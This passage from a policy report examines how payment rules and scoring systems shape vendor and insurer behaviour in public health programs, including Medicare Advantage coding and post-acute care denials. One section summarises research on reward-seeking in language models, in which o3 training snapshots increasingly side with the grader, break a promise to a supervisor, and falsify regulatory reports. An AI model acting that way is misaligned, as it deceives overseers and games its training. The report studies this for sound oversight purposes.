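An agency can try to measure such responses in advance. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, much like the apps Kenyan lenders use to calculate credit scores. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what their phone use suggested about them.

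In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behavior, and in others the app rewarded one randomly chosen behavior, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how costly each behavior was to change. They assumed, as in the model by Hennessy and Goodhart described earlier, that this cost grows with the square of the change. They estimated that a reward of one cent per text would produce about 29 extra texts a week, while one cent per outgoing call would produce about two extra calls.

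They then built two kinds of scoring rule. For the standard kind, they used LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, and assumed that behavior would stay the same. The "strategy-robust" kind accounted for the expected manipulation. To identify high earners, for instance, the standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, reduced the penalty for sent texts to 0.107 cents and gave no weight to received texts, except for a small penalty on texts sent or received in the evening.

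In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were high earners, for example. The researchers randomly assigned which rule applied and whether people could see its formula. The table shows the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what the rule paid and what an error-free rule would have paid, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

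| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Past behavior, no rewards | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rewards, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rewards, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

A buyer who compared the standard and robust rules on past records would have chosen the standard one, which did worse in use. When the formulas were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference could easily have been chance. The standard rule's error was 23% higher with its formula disclosed than with it hidden. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than that same hidden standard rule's. The smaller increase is useful to a public agency, which may have to explain its decisions.

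Secrecy offered some protection. When participants didn't know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the wrong direction. But a secret formula can fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day.

The size of the gain may not carry over to other programs. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they chose which characteristics to test partly by whether the two rules differed enough, so 11% may overstate the typical benefit. Their model was also better at ranking rules than at forecasting errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64. The participants were individuals playing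 for small sums, whereas a clinic has more money at stake and employs billing staff, who may record more diagnoses if a score rewards doing so.

A vendor might propose to retrain the model whenever behavior changes, but in a public program each round of retraining would mean real decisions about people. In one of the researchers' simulations, every retrained rule looked accurate on the latest data and then failed once people responded to it. After 1,000 rounds, the process was still switching between two bad rules. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

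Random rewards are impractical for many agencies, but most can survey people cheaply. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics, research staff and online workers in the United States, how Kenyans would change their phone use if someone paid them to. The answers correlated at only 0.30 with the difficulty of changing each behavior, as measured in the experiment. But in simulations, a rule built from the survey kept most of the robust rule's advantage in guessing income and none of it in guessing intelligence. An agency could ask billing clerks and caseworkers which inputs they could change within a week, and how hard that would be.

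## How payment tied to a metric changes what a vendor builds

In the Kenyan experiment, only the participants could earn money from the scoring rules. The researchers who wrote the rules just wanted them to be accurate. When a government buys a system, the vendor that writes the rules may also earn money from the results, and it can keep changing the software throughout the contract. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here, the agency) pays an agent (the vendor) whose work it can only partly observe.

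### Paying for one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers bonuses based on test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of what the tests covered. Standard models of incentives gave the agent a single task, so they could not represent the opponents' worry. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives the agent several tasks that compete for attention.

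When the principal can measure one task but not the other, and the agent doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

rate = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and d is how much unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra hour of looking for wasteful requests is worth $100 to an agency, and an extra hour of helping clinics correct their paperwork is worth $120. If each extra hour of looking for wasteful requests takes half an hour away from helping clinics, the best bonus rate is $40 an hour. If it takes away a full hour, the formula gives −$20, so the agency should offer no bonus. When one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the best rate rises.

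Their starkest result concerns home renovation. A client can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those unmeasured qualities, the best contract of this type pays a fixed fee with no bonus. This assumes that builders will do a certain amount of work willingly, and will divide it as the client prefers when no bonus favors one part of the job. A vendor's nurses may behave this way, but it is less clear that its shareholders would.

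Some performance pay is consistent with this result. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that bonuses for timely completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, cites a windshield installer whose output rose when it switched from salaries to piece rates. He also describes Sears auto-repair shops, which paid mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs, and Sears dropped the plan in 1992. Like those mechanics, a reviewer paid for each denial judges what someone needs and earns more by giving one particular answer.

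### Why correlation is the wrong test of a paid metric

The economist George Baker asked what makes a performance measure worth paying for. In Gibbons's simple version of the model, a vendor chooses how much to do of two activities, a₁ and a₂. Apart from random noise, the public benefit y and the metric p are

y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

The vendor receives a fixed sum plus b for each unit of p, and the cost of each activity grows with its square. It therefore does g₁b of the first activity and g₂b of the second. The f values, which describe the public benefit, have no influence on its choice. The best rate for the agency to set is

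b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

Suppose the first activity is identifying unnecessary requests and the second is making the request form harder to complete. Each unit of either adds 1 to recorded savings. The first also adds 1 to the public benefit, while the second subtracts h from it, so the best rate is (1 − h)/2. If the harder form does no harm, the vendor should get half of the recorded savings. If h is 0.5, it should get a quarter, and if h is 1, it should get nothing. The agency cannot choose a rate that encourages only the first activity, because a lower rate reduces both. Gibbons's version also assumes that the activities don't compete for time, so hiring more staff would not solve the problem.

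A metric can correlate closely with the goal it stands for and still reward the wrong actions. In Gibbons's example, a company's earnings and stock price may rise and fall together with the business cycle even though a manager who is paid on earnings neglects the long term. In a month with many unnecessary scan requests, recorded savings and the waste avoided will both go up. The two figures would correlate closely, but an agency couldn't tell from that what the vendor does to earn its fee. Conversely, a noisy metric may be a good basis for payment if the actions that raise it are the right ones. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) separates distortion, which concerns the actions a measure rewards, from risk, which concerns how much the measure varies for reasons outside the agent's control.

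The tests in the previous section use records from before anyone earned a fee, so they can't measure this distortion. An official can at least list everything a vendor could do to raise the metric and mark which would help the public.

A vendor's incentives also depend on how the fee is structured. If a bonus is due when savings reach $5 million by year-end, a vendor that reaches that total in October has little reason to find more, while one that is $100,000 short in mid-December has a strong reason to find the rest from any source it can.

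### Cutting costs under a fixed price

A flat fee removes the reward for denials but creates a different problem. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model a contractor that receives a fixed price and keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Their main application is private prisons, where a contract cannot specify every aspect of quality. Effort e spent on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Society would want this effort to continue until

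c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

where c′ and b′ are the extra saving and the extra loss of quality from a little more effort, and 1 is the cost of that effort. The contractor continues until

c′(e) = 1

because it doesn't pay for the lost quality. A public employee needs the government's approval for any cost cut, so the two sides bargain over the saving after subtracting the loss of quality. But the employee receives at most half of that net gain, and therefore makes too little effort.

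To compare these errors, suppose that effort e saves 20√e thousand dollars. The table shows the net gain to society for an employee who cannot be replaced and so keeps the full half.

| Quality lost per dollar saved | Ideal effort | Contractor | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $81,000 | $80,000 | $61,000 |
| 50 cents | $25,000 | $0 | $19,000 |

With these numbers, the contractor is the better choice if each dollar saved reduces the value of quality by less than about 33 cents. The example leaves out efforts to improve quality, which a contractor has at least as strong an incentive to make as an employee does. With those included, Hart and colleagues find that private provision is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower.

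In their model, Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, but in medical review, refusing necessary treatment easily could. They also expect competition to help when users can judge quality and go elsewhere, but patients don't choose the company that reviews their requests. Under a flat fee, the most obvious cost for that company to cut is the time its reviewers spend on each case.

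### One score, two thresholds

Suppose that a denial saves $10,000 if the treatment is unnecessary and does $30,000 of harm if the patient needs it. If p is the probability that the treatment is unnecessary, the expected public gain from a denial is

$10,000 × p − $30,000 × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 75%, so that should be the threshold.

Now suppose that the vendor earns $2,000 for each denial and spends $150 on each review. It always keeps the fee when the denial was right. When the denial was wrong, it still keeps the fee 60% of the time, because some patients never appeal and some appeals fail. Its expected gain is

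$2,000 × p + $2,000 × 0.6 × (1 − p) − $150 = $1,050 + $800 × p

| Chance that care is unnecessary | Public gain from denial | Vendor's gain from denial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$30,000 | $1,050 |
| 25% | −$20,000 | $1,250 |
| 50% | −$10,000 | $1,450 |
| 75% | $0 | $1,650 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $1,850 |

The vendor profits from denying a request whatever its score, even when the patient certainly needs the treatment. It still prefers to deny the most wasteful requests, so it ranks cases in the same order the public would. The harm comes from continuing too far down that list, so an auditor who checks only the clearest denials will find them sound.

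The 60% figure is invented but plausible. AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organization, reports that 80.7% of appealed denials are reversed. If appeals of wrong denials succeeded at that rate, the vendor would keep 60% of its fees for those denials if about half of the patients appealed, and 92% if one in ten did.

Clawback, which means taking back a fee when someone reverses the decision that earned it, helps less than one might expect. Even if the agency recovered the fee for every wrong denial, the vendor would still profit whenever p was above 7.5%, since it would be risking only the $150 review. (Later sections cover WISeR's fee and its rules on reversals, as well as contract remedies.)

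### What holds the vendor back

Few vendors would deny everything, because the fee is only one of their incentives. Clinicians are the most immediate restraint. If a doctor must sign each denial, the doctor's conscience and medical license are at stake as well as the company's revenue. But if a company's doctors refuse to sign only when treatment is more likely than not to be necessary, the threshold ends up at 50%, still well below 75%.

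The agency can also audit the vendor or end the contract. In the example, the vendor's threshold would reach 75% if each wrong denial cost it a further $6,600 on average. A vendor that expects $10 million in future profit from the contract would face that cost if every 15 wrong denials raised its chance of losing the contract by one percentage point. That risk is plausible only if the agency finds the wrong denials.

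A reputation for frequent denials may be a selling point to clients that want lower spending. EviCore told insurers that it could return three dollars for each dollar they spent, ProPublica reports. Its salespeople also boasted of a 15% increase in denials, according to a summary of the investigation from the North Carolina Medical Society. The same summary lists EviCore's refusal rate in Arkansas since 2021 as almost 20%, counting partial refusals, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. Part of that gap may come from the kinds of treatment EviCore reviews, so the gap doesn't show how much effect any payment arrangement had.

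### Seven ways the fee reaches the product

A vendor can respond to the fee without anyone deciding to deny necessary care. Managers test changes and keep only the ones that improve revenue. The dollar figures below continue the example and assume a fee of 20% of averted spending.

The first opportunity is the choice of label. A vendor that keeps its fee only if a denial stands has a reason to train its model to predict which denials will stand, and the model can do that partly by learning who doesn't appeal. Suppose two patients both need treatment, and one has an 80% chance of appealing while the other has a 10% chance. At AcademyHealth's reversal rate, the vendor would keep its fee 35% of the time for the first and 92% for the second, so the model would favor denying the second. In a STAT investigation of Medicare Advantage, Ross and Herman describe insurers using algorithms to predict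 when they can stop paying for a patient's treatment. That may not be when the patient has recovered enough to manage without it.

The threshold is easier to change because changing it requires no retraining. Suppose a vendor adjusts a setting like EviCore's "dial" so that another 5,000 requests go to reviewers, who deny 30% of them. The reviews cost $750,000, and the denials earn $3 million before any reversals. Nobody has told the reviewers to be stricter, and the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

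Software also needs a default for requests with a missing document. It can approve them, hold them, ask the clinic for the document or refuse. If 90% of the patients in these requests need the treatment, refusing costs the public an average of $26,000 per case and earns the vendor $1,130. The harm is smaller when the clinic promptly resubmits the request, though the patient still has to wait. In the vendor's records, the refusal looks like a paperwork problem, and the stated reason, a missing document, is true.

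A vendor paid a flat fee saves money by shortening reviews, whichever way the decisions go. If it is paid a fee for denials, it saves that money and also earns more if hurried reviewers tend to refuse whatever they can't quickly confirm. Thorough review may then reduce revenue, because a nurse who spends another ten minutes on a file may find the evidence that justifies approval.

The vendor keeps more of its fees when applicants find it harder to appeal. If a confusing appeals letter raises the share of fees kept on wrong denials from 60% to 80%, the vendor gains an average of $400 per wrong denial by leaving the letter unchanged. A patient can lose far more. One patient in Ross and Herman's investigation fought a denial for more than a year before a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars. By then she had spent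 her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid.

Vendors may also have a say in which cases they review. Hart and colleagues note that critics of privatization fear private schools and hospitals will find ways to turn away expensive pupils and patients without breaking their contracts. A vendor that earns a share of savings would instead do better to concentrate on expensive treatments, even if nearly all of them are necessary. If it earns 20% of averted spending, it would lose money on a $150 review of any item that costs less than $750. Reviewing a $500 test that is unnecessary 60% of the time would be worthwhile for the public, since an accurate review would save $300 on average, but the vendor would lose money on it.

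Lastly, payment tied to a metric can change the order in which engineers fix faults. Suppose that one bug wrongly approves 1,000 unnecessary treatments a month and another wrongly denies 1,000 necessary ones. The wrongful approvals waste $10 million of public money and cost the vendor $1.85 million in profit, while the wrongful denials do $30 million of harm and earn the vendor $1.05 million. A manager who ranks repairs by their effect on revenue will fix the approval bug first and may never get to the other. The approval bug is also easier to notice because revenue falls below forecast, while the denial bug is found only through complaints, appeals or an audit. Maintenance failures can harm patients whatever their cause, as with EviCore's outdated cancer guidelines.

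People often argue about the motives behind such systems. When ProPublica investigated PxDx, a system Cigna uses to review claims after treatment, Ron Howrigon, whose company helps doctors in disputes with insurers, called it "a system built to deny claims." Cigna replied that PxDx only determines when the insurer won't pay, and does not prevent anyone from receiving care. An auditor doesn't need to settle what the designers intended, and would get more use from records of which versions the company tested, which it kept and how each affected revenue.

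### When the model learns what its grader rewards

Like vendors responding to a fee, some AI models can learn to pursue whatever earns a high score in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether this can produce "reward-seeking", in which a model bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The work, by OpenAI and the AI-testing organization Apollo Research, examined language models in training, not a public program or a vendor's product.

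Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

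gap = how often the model uses the style when the grader wants it and users don't − how often it uses the style when users want it and the grader doesn't

A large positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference, and failed because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. Stating the preference in a prompt would not work well either, since a capable model may recognize the test.

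The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

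Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
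|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that reading so many documents about honesty made both copies more honest, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone.

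The method also produced plausible results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. The cheating version's average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method worked less well on a model the researchers had trained to please users. On three of four tests, that model still appeared to favor the grader slightly, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to weak training rather than a flaw in the measurement.

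These results don't apply to a conventional scoring model that only estimates the chance of approval, because it has no representation of a grader. They matter more if a vendor uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that reads medical files and recommends decisions. If the training rewards denials that survive appeal, the model might learn to write refusals that are hard to challenge. An acceptance test in which the correct decision always earns the highest score could not reveal this. The agency would also need test files in which the correct decision differs from the one the training rewards, such as the file of a patient who clearly needs treatment but whose doctor has sent a poorly written request.

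## Contracts that pay by diagnosis or by member: Medicare Advantage

The government pays a Medicare Advantage plan a monthly sum for each member, however much care the member uses, and pays more for members with more illness on record. A plan can therefore raise its profit by recording more diagnoses or by paying for less care, and insurers use software for both. By 2023 these plans covered more than 30 million people, a majority of those eligible for Medicare, so a small error in each payment adds up to billions of dollars.

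### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays plans more for members who are likely to need more care. Without this risk adjustment, plans would profit by avoiding sick people. CMS gives each member a weight for age and sex, then adds a weight for each of certain diagnoses recorded in the previous year. The total is the member's risk score, and a score of 1 represents a person with average costs. Because plans record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do, the law requires CMS to cut plans' scores by at least 5.9%. CMS then multiplies the reduced score by a base rate to calculate the payment.

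The example below uses a base rate of $1,000 a month and invented but realistic weights, and leaves out some smaller adjustments. The member is a 76-year-old woman with diabetes. A later search of her records adds a diagnosis of heart failure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 0.36 |
| Risk score | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Score after the 5.9% cut | 0.583 | 0.922 |
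| Monthly payment | $583 | $922 |
| Yearly payment | $7,001 | $11,066 |

The added diagnosis brings the plan $4,065 a year. If the woman has heart failure, the money helps pay for her treatment, and the plan would have received too little without the diagnosis. Otherwise, the plan is paid for an illness she doesn't have.

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to overpayment. CMS calculates the weights from spending in traditional Medicare, which pays most doctors per service and so gives them less reason to list every condition. Suppose severe heart failure adds $6,000 a year to a patient's costs, mild heart failure adds $1,000, and doctors in traditional Medicare record only the severe cases. The weight for heart failure will then be worth $6,000. A plan that records equal numbers of severe and mild cases will receive $6,000 for each, although the condition adds an average of only $3,500 per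 patient to its costs. The plan's records are accurate, but the relationship between diagnosis and cost held only when doctors recorded diagnoses as they do in traditional Medicare. This is close to what Goodhart originally meant.

### Searching the charts

In a chart review, a plan's staff or contractors reread medical records to find diagnoses missing from the doctors' bills. Coding software speeds this up by searching notes, test results and prescriptions for signs of a condition that counts toward the plan's payment. It suggests a code, and a human coder or the patient's doctor confirms or rejects it. Some of the missing diagnoses are real, as when a patient takes insulin but has no diagnosis of diabetes on file.

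The same search could also find diagnoses that should come out of the record, but the plan loses money when it removes them. Suppose that 1,000 charts contain 60 missing diagnoses and 40 unsupported ones, each worth $4,065. Correcting both kinds of error brings in a net $81,300, while adding the 60 and leaving the 40 in place brings in $243,900. A vendor that searches only for missing diagnoses could truthfully report that coders confirmed all its suggestions. An auditor should therefore count how many codes a review deleted as well as how many it added.

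Two groups of shareholders in UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, allege in court that the company shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing (Hughes (2026), in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*). The industry critic Wendell Potter writes that the audit allegedly found $200 million in unsupported diagnoses and that the chief executive backed ending it (Potter (2026), in *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

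In a larger case, affiliates of the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million to settle government allegations about their Medicare Advantage coding. The government alleged that Kaiser searched patients' histories for possible diagnoses and urged doctors to add them to the records of past visits, sometimes more than a year afterward. It also alleged that Kaiser linked bonuses to goals for added diagnoses. The settlement included no finding of liability.

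### What the extra coding costs

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will spend 14%, or $76 billion, more on plan members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Not all of this is due to coding. A MedPAC summary (2026) attributes roughly 11% to "favorable selection", meaning that people who join plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. Prior authorization may contribute if people who expect to need a lot of care avoid plans that require it.

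Coding accounts for most of the rest. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal watchdog, reports MedPAC's estimate that coding makes plan members' scores 10.3% higher than they would be in traditional Medicare (CRFB's *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade*). The 5.9% cut removes part of that:

1.103 × 0.941 = 1.038

That leaves an excess of about 4%, or roughly $20 billion a year.

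Insurers dispute the estimate. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS leaders that found a coding difference of only 1.5% to 2%. If that is the difference left after the 5.9% cut, extra coding costs about $8 billion to $11 billion a year, around half of what MedPAC's figures imply. If it is the difference before the cut, the cut already more than covers it. In a statement quoted in Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, insurers also complain that MedPAC ignores the "superior value" of their plans. Many plans do offer dental care and other extras, but that has no bearing on whether a diagnosis is correct.

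MedPAC has revised its estimate of the coding difference for 2025 from 16.4% to 12.5%. It acknowledges that the available data often can't separate the causes of higher scores, but it argues that the payments are too high whatever the cause. The USC Schaeffer Center similarly measures overpayment against the coding norms of traditional Medicare, so a plan can be overpaid without recording anything false.

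The government has tried changing the payment formula. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs* (2026), the total overpayment fell from an estimated $84 billion in 2025, largely because of a new risk adjustment model that CMS finished phasing in in 2026. In January 2026, CMS also proposed to stop counting diagnoses that come only from chart reviews not linked to a particular visit. Both measures reduce what a plan can gain by searching for diagnoses, so they work even if nobody catches individual errors.

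In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible plan contracts each year, up from about 60, and increase its team of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000. But in September 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule that allowed CMS to apply the error rate in a sample to a plan's whole contract. If auditors found $100,000 in overpayments among 200 sampled members of a 50,000-member plan, applying that error rate to everyone would mean the plan owed $25 million. Without that step, it would owe $100,000, which is too little to change coding practices.

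### Why a plan gains when care ends sooner

After a stroke or a broken hip, many older people go from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation, a form of post-acute care. The monthly payment a Medicare Advantage plan receives doesn't depend on how long a member stays there, so each extra day reduces the plan's profit.

Suppose each day of a stay costs the plan $500 and the plan ends the stay five days early, saving $2,500. The plan also pays if the patient then has to return to the hospital. At $15,000 per readmission, ending the stay early loses money only if it raises the chance of readmission by more than about 17 percentage points. A plan therefore has more reason to be careful than the vendor in the previous section, which earned a fee for each denial and paid nothing toward later treatment. But the calculation leaves out a daughter who gives up work to look after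 her father, or a patient who never walks properly again but doesn't return to the hospital. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, recovery is harder to measure than the number of days.

Shorter stays are sometimes better, and traditional Medicare gives nursing facilities the opposite incentive, to prolong stays, by paying them for each day. The legal test for coverage is a better standard than either payment rule. Plans must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, which includes a stay for someone who needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that can practically be provided only in a facility. Coverage should end when the patient no longer meets that test.

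### When an estimate becomes a staff target

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need to stay. It was built by naviHealth, a company that began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019 and became part of UnitedHealth Group in 2020. The software compares a new patient with past ones, in a database of about six million patients according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Past stays, like past costs, may not match what patients needed.

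UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that estimates how much function a patient may regain, the risk of readmission and the help the patient will need at home, so that staff can order safety equipment or arrange home care in time. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, handle ongoing stays. They can approve more days but can't refuse them, and must refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors. UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict.

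The company does say that coordinators use the estimate to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be there, although they make the final choice. The software could therefore influence denials even if no doctor ever sees its output. A patient first reviewed on day 14 could lose coverage earlier than one first reviewed on day 20. Medicare requires periodic assessments, so early reviews aren't improper in themselves.

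Staff targets would make the influence much stronger. Potter, citing reporting by STAT based on internal documents, writes that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the estimates are right on average but patients' real needs typically differ from them by five days (one standard deviation), only about 3% of patients would need a stay within four hours of the estimate. If the target applied to a coordinator's average over 100 patients, the average stay needed would fall within that range only about a quarter of the time. Coordinators could meet such a target reliably only by changing when patients leave.

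A target like this also makes the evidence about the software unreliable. Once staff bring the length of stays closer to the estimates, the estimates look more accurate, and a model retrained on the new records learns from stays it helped to shorten. An official who saw the error fall each year might think the model had improved. A better test would compare the estimates with independent judgments of when patients were ready to leave.

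### The Senate investigation

UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The company's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. The subcommittee's majority staff based the report on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna.

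These figures are strong evidence that refusals rose, but they show little about nH Predict because most concern whether a patient could enter a facility, while the lawsuit described below centers on when coverage of a stay ended. UnitedHealth states that its doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorization and that coordinators stopped using it in those reviews in May 2023. However, the investigators found a January 2022 presentation in which a coordinator used it to determine a hospital patient's "optimal" placement. They did not determine whether software or human discretion produced the refusals, but considered the pattern troubling either way.

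In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested another tool, an "auto authorization model" that made reviews faster and increased denials. According to minutes of an internal meeting, denials rose because the original reviewers had missed evidence against the requests. That may be correct, but denials would also have risen if the software had made reviewers too strict. Doctors who didn't know the model's output would have to review the additional denials to determine which explanation was right. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

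Documents show that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. A company could use such predictions to correct bad denials early, or to concentrate denials on people unlikely to appeal. The documents don't show whether the company used such predictions for either purpose.

At CVS, the refusal rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, while the number of requests subject to review grew by 57.5% and membership grew by about 40%. That is about 12% more reviews per member, so even a constant refusal rate would mean more refusals per member. An auditor who tracked only the refusal rate would have missed this change. CVS also found that a model built to "Maximize Approvals" threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should deny. In 2022 the company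 gave low priority to a plan for reducing prior authorization because the plan would have lost too much in savings.

Humana's case shows that refusals can rise without AI. Its refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after its reviewers attended training sessions. The investigators found no evidence of how much Humana used predictive software to deny requests.

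LeadingAge (2026), which represents nonprofit providers of care for older people, reports that the health department's inspector general has found continued and sometimes worsening barriers to post-acute care in these plans. In July 2026, two senators wrote to the same three insurers asking for records.

### Where the lawsuit stands

The lawsuit over nH Predict began in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. Their "90% error rate" is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure can't be the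 error rate for all denials.

In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal in good faith. Both depend on whether the company kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The court can decide these claims without determining whether any patient needed more care.

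The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about what nH Predict was designed to achieve, projected savings on post-acute care, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff. The documents could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it. The company may withhold the software's source code, data and rules. The judge deferred the question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

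UnitedHealth still denies the allegations. In September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let it add a new defense, the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The court has not certified the case as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, requires the plaintiffs to request certification by December 31, 2026, and says the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the court has since extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to others.

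### Three questions for any payment rule

An official can work out much of this before a contract starts by asking which recorded event raises the vendor's revenue, who records it, and what the program loses if the record is wrong. When a contract pays a fixed sum, providing care doesn't change the vendor's revenue, so the first question is instead which recorded event lowers the vendor's costs.

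| Payment rule | Event that pays | Who records it | Loss if the record is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra payment per diagnosis | A diagnosis enters the record | Doctors and the plan's coders | Public money spent on illness the patient doesn't have |
| Fixed sum per member | A reviewer finds that a patient no longer needs care | The plan's staff | Care to which the patient was entitled |
| Daily rate for a nursing facility | The patient stays another day | The facility | Public money, and the patient's time at home |

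The questions also apply outside health care. A jobs program that pays a contractor whenever a client starts work relies on the contractor to report the start date, and it may pay for jobs that last only a week. The agency could ask employers or check payroll tax records, which the contractor doesn't control.

The last column also helps an agency decide when to check. The agency can recover money years after paying for a false diagnosis, if its audit rules allow. But a patient who went home too early can't get back the missed weeks of rehabilitation, so someone independent has to check the decision to send a patient home while the patient is still in the facility.

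## A worked case: Medicare's share-of-savings contract

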